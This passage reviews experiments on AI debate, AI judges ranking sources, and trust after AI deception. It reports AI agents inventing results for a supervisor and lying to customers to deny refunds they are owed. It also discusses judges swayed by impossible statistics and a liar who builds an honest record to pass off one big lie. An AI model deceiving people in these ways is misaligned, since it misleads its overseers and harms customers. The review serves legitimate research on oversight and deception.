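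Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used more people but collected fewer judgements. Each of 507 people judged one question, drawn from ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported early research. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

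Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. In a separate group, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The debate group started below that, and some of its gain may have come from mistaken people becoming unsure and guessing. The final scores are therefore a fairer comparison than the changes. They differ by about 9 points, close to the 10-point gap in the COVID-19 experiment.

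Combining judges' separate votes improved accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to the confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

### When an AI judge benefits from an opponent

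AI judges have had less consistent results. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debate, more often than the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent and lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These models started out much more accurate than the human judges, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy, and a skilful argument for the wrong answer had more room to reduce it.

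Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem if they were all copies of one model. The researchers gave some members of a seven-judge panel a true general belief and others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. On panels made up of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Copies of one model probably share the same weaknesses.

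*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for some of the mixed results. In the experiment, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer. The researchers scored judges on recognising both right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

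The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when there was a critic. One of these judges, the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the reviewed cases where it reached a correct verdict without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and often just summarised the disagreement,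 treating claims it could have checked as testimony.

We can't tell from this experiment whether a better critic or a more careful judge matters more, because both were missing in the same two pairs. Elasky and colleagues did find that the critic's first statement produced almost all of the gain, and that later exchanges changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairs. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't match the gain from debate.

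### Debaters arguing against their own views

A debater that defends a wrong answer may believe it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to measure belief separately from correctness. They asked four AI models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, repeated and reworded each question, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. The models then debated both sides before an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

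All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. This is only weak evidence that insincere argument is a handicap, because the questions had no established right answers and the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. The judge chose the same side in about 85 per cent of the debates on a given question, whoever was arguing. A different AI judge, which compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

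When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker won more often than chance would explain in all but one pairing. The judge might mistake the advantage of speaking second for better evidence, much as Demski feared when he discussed who should have the last word. Debaters can avoid this advantage by writing their arguments for each round at the same time, without seeing each other's.

### How AI systems rank sources

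An AI system that answers questions from web pages also has to decide whom to believe, usually without a debate opponent to help. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for a person named Sarah Kim. The researchers then labelled the tables with invented sources and measured how much the labels changed the models' choices.

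Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are reasonable first guesses about a source with no known history, but they don't show how a model would respond to learning that a particular agency had lied. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could also reverse the preference, which is the same mistake as counting a rumour five times because five people passed it on. Schuster and colleagues used further training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent, while keeping most of the models' original preferences among sources.

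Knowing which sources are better doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the bad ones. For *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), an AI model wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of encyclopedias, newspapers, internet forums and fan fiction. In one story, a mother waiting for help with her son's care remembers that a disability institute has a budget of $9.5 billion, while an encyclopedia entry gives $11 billion.

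When models saw both documents, they were fairly good at choosing the encyclopedia, especially if they reasoned at length before answering. When an untrustworthy document was the only one with an answer, most models repeated its figure nearly every time, although they had been told to ignore such sources and say "I don't know". Every model could say which sources were better when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked directly. A model can choose between two sources by ranking them, but with only one it has to decide whether that source is good enough to use. The models in this test are now old, so their exact error rates have limited use.

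### Impressive statistics that can't be true

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, kept the source the same and changed how it presented its evidence. Six models read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates, for example of how many customers a company had kept. One source disagreed with the rest. In some versions it gave only a number. In others it described a sensible method, sometimes with statistics that were either valid or impossible.

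One impossible statistic was a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that shows how precise an estimate is) only 0.06 percentage points wide. With a sample of 2,400 customers and a retention rate near 75 per cent, it should have been about 3.5 points wide.

Adding valid statistics to the description of the method moved the models' estimates further towards the source, and adding impossible statistics moved them about 74 per cent as far. Yet when the models reviewed the source's claim alone, all six spotted the impossible interval at least 95 per cent of the time. In a harder marketing example, no model identified the flaw more than 23 per cent of the time, so the main problem there was failure to recognise the error rather than failure to use what they knew.

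Noticing an error didn't always stop a model from relying on the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that one interval looked suspiciously narrow, but still gave the source significant weight. The source's estimate was 49 per cent, while the others averaged about 82, and the model's final estimate was 52 to 55.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical tests to run. They conclude that this produced general scepticism instead of better judgement, because the models that relied less on impossible statistics also relied less on valid ones. But for two of the models, reliance fell more when the statistics were impossible than when they were valid. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the dissenter, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Claude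 Opus 4.5's score fell about twice as far for impossible statistics as for valid ones. The other four models did worse, and some relied more on impossible statistics with the checklist than without it.

This experiment tested whether models can spot bad evidence. The models knew nothing about the source's past, so it didn't test how they judge known liars. The results suggest that a known liar could regain influence over an AI judge by adding precise-looking numbers, but the experiment didn't test that either.

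### Relying on a partner who sometimes fails

Of the experiments on AI judges of sources, the one in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) comes closest to testing how models use a speaker's record. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions, such as whether to rely on a partner, check the work, help, or take over. The rules give the chance of each outcome and the cost of each action, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

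The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made all three decisions correctly in 314 scenarios. The other six models did so in 57 to 82 per cent of them. The researchers also gave each model pairs of histories, which might differ in whether the partner had succeeded or failed. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its behaviour in all 36 pairs, but chose the best action for both histories in only 86 per cent of them. In one scenario, it was right to become more cautious after a failure, but bought more protection than the risk justified. A listener can make the same mistake with a liar by correctly taking their record into account but discounting what they say now too heavily.

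Several models also paid for tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip an early test of a partner, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that would reduce their expected losses by only 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary tests couldn't have led to a better decision, whatever the result. The warehouse owner would make this mistake by paying to measure a beam again after deciding to replace it.

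These models often checked too much, while the ones reading the workplace chat checked too little. This may be because Chu and Huang listed checking among the available actions, while the models reading the chat had to come up with it on their own. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

Most of the partners in these scenarios fail because they are unreliable, and none has a record of lying, so the results may not apply to liars.

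### Trust after an AI system deceives

Two other experiments let trust change over a series of conversations, but in both the researchers partly decided in advance how it would change.

In *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an AI worker completed 14 consulting tasks for a start-up while an AI supervisor gave feedback. Surprise events, such as investors threatening to withdraw money, made it tempting to invent results. After each attempt, the supervisor rated its trust in the worker from −1 to 1. A separate AI auditor later read the whole record and marked the deceptive passages. Across 11 models, the share of interactions the auditor marked as deceptive ranged from 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek V3-0324. Models that deceived more earned less trust, and DeepSeek V3-0324's average rating fell below −0.75.

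However, the supervisor was told that trust was a measure of honesty, that passing off outside data as the company's own was deception, and that repeated deception was a serious breach. It was also told that trust might be hard to regain after a serious deception but could recover after a long honest period. The low scores therefore don't show how an AI supervisor would treat a deceptive worker without such instructions. The scores do suggest that the supervisor noticed some of the deception, since it never saw the auditor's findings. But the models being compared also differed in the quality of their work, and under the supervisor's instructions, consistently poor work could lower trust too.

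Xu and colleagues also compared an auditor that could read the whole history with one that looked only at the step after each surprise event. The first auditor found 7.1 per cent more deception. It caught some delayed misstatements and quiet omissions that didn't stand out at any single step.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test of AI customer-service agents. Each case begins with a neutral question to confirm that the agent knows what the customer is owed, such as a refund to the original card. The agent then learns that the company would prefer not to pay, and talks to an AI customer. An agent that then denies the refund isn't simply ignorant of the rule, so this test comes closer to identifying lies than one that only counts false statements.

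The customer starts with high, medium or low trust, which determines how readily it looks up the company's policy. Low-trust customers caught 72 per cent of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most often without being told to, while high-trust customers caught 32 per cent. The researchers wrote the rule linking trust to checking, so these figures show how much checking helped catch lies under that rule, not whether a real customer, or an AI system left to itself, would check more after being deceived. The figures also count only lies, so they don't show how much time low-trust customers spent checking honest answers.

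The researchers also set the rules for how the customer's trust would change. A lie that the customer detected lowered trust the most, and honest conversations slowly restored it. The researchers didn't set how often the agents lied, but measured it. These 11 models lied in about 38 per cent of cases whether the customer began with high, medium or low trust. The agents couldn't see the customer's trust level, so we don't know whether they would have lied less to a customer they knew was suspicious.

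### An experiment on the record itself

None of these ten studies presents judges with the same argument both from a speaker with a disclosed record of lying and from one without. The four on debate test single debates between speakers with no known history. *Whose Facts Win?* and *The SMeL Test* test kinds of source, and the workplace chat study tests how a source presents its evidence. Chu and Huang vary a partner's record, but mostly of successes and failures. In the two experiments on changing trust, lies can accumulate during the conversations, but what the speaker says also changes.

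A better experiment would keep the argument's wording the same and change only what the judge knows about the debater. Researchers could write most of the debate themselves and let the AI system decide only whether to include a fixed sentence, such as "The report's appendix supports this answer." An honest system and a dishonest one would use the same sentence, but the dishonest one would use it more often when it was false, so a system's real record would help judges predict whether the sentence was true. An invented record would predict nothing, and judges who ignored it would do best.

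Each judge would see one of three records for the debater. For example, reviewers might have checked 20 of its earlier statements and found no false ones, five honest errors, or five lies. To tell errors from lies, researchers could first ask the system a neutral question, as in the customer-service test. Half of the judges could also read the appendix, while the other half would have only the debater's claims about its contents.

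Suppose every system includes the sentence when it is true. When it is false, the system with the clean record includes it 10 per cent of the time, and the liar 50 per cent of the time. A judge who knows these rates and starts out 50 per cent confident that the appendix supports the answer should become about 91 per cent confident if the system with the clean record includes the sentence, and 67 per cent confident if the liar does. Judges who can read and understand the appendix should reach the same belief whoever the debater is. If they still believe the liar less, they are dismissing good evidence because of its source. Judges who can't read the appendix are ignoring the record if they believe both debaters equally.

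If a system with a record of honest errors includes the false sentence as often as the liar does, judges should discount both equally. If they discounted the liar more, they would be reacting to the dishonesty itself or expecting it to do more damage than the figures showed.

Researchers should ask judges for probabilities as well as verdicts. They could also let judges pay to read the appendix, to see whether a bad record makes people check more or just believe less. Neither debater should have the last word, and judges would need to know that the debaters were different models.

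To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 per cent, such an experiment would need about 360 judgements for each version compared, or more than 2,000 for six versions. At 11 minutes each, the average in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, these would take people about 400 hours in total, though AI judges could work much faster.

Fixed wording also limits what the experiment can show, because the systems couldn't adapt their arguments to judges who would see their records. To find out whether a system would build up a record of honesty and then use it to pass off one big lie, researchers would need a long series of live debates, with the most important question near the end.
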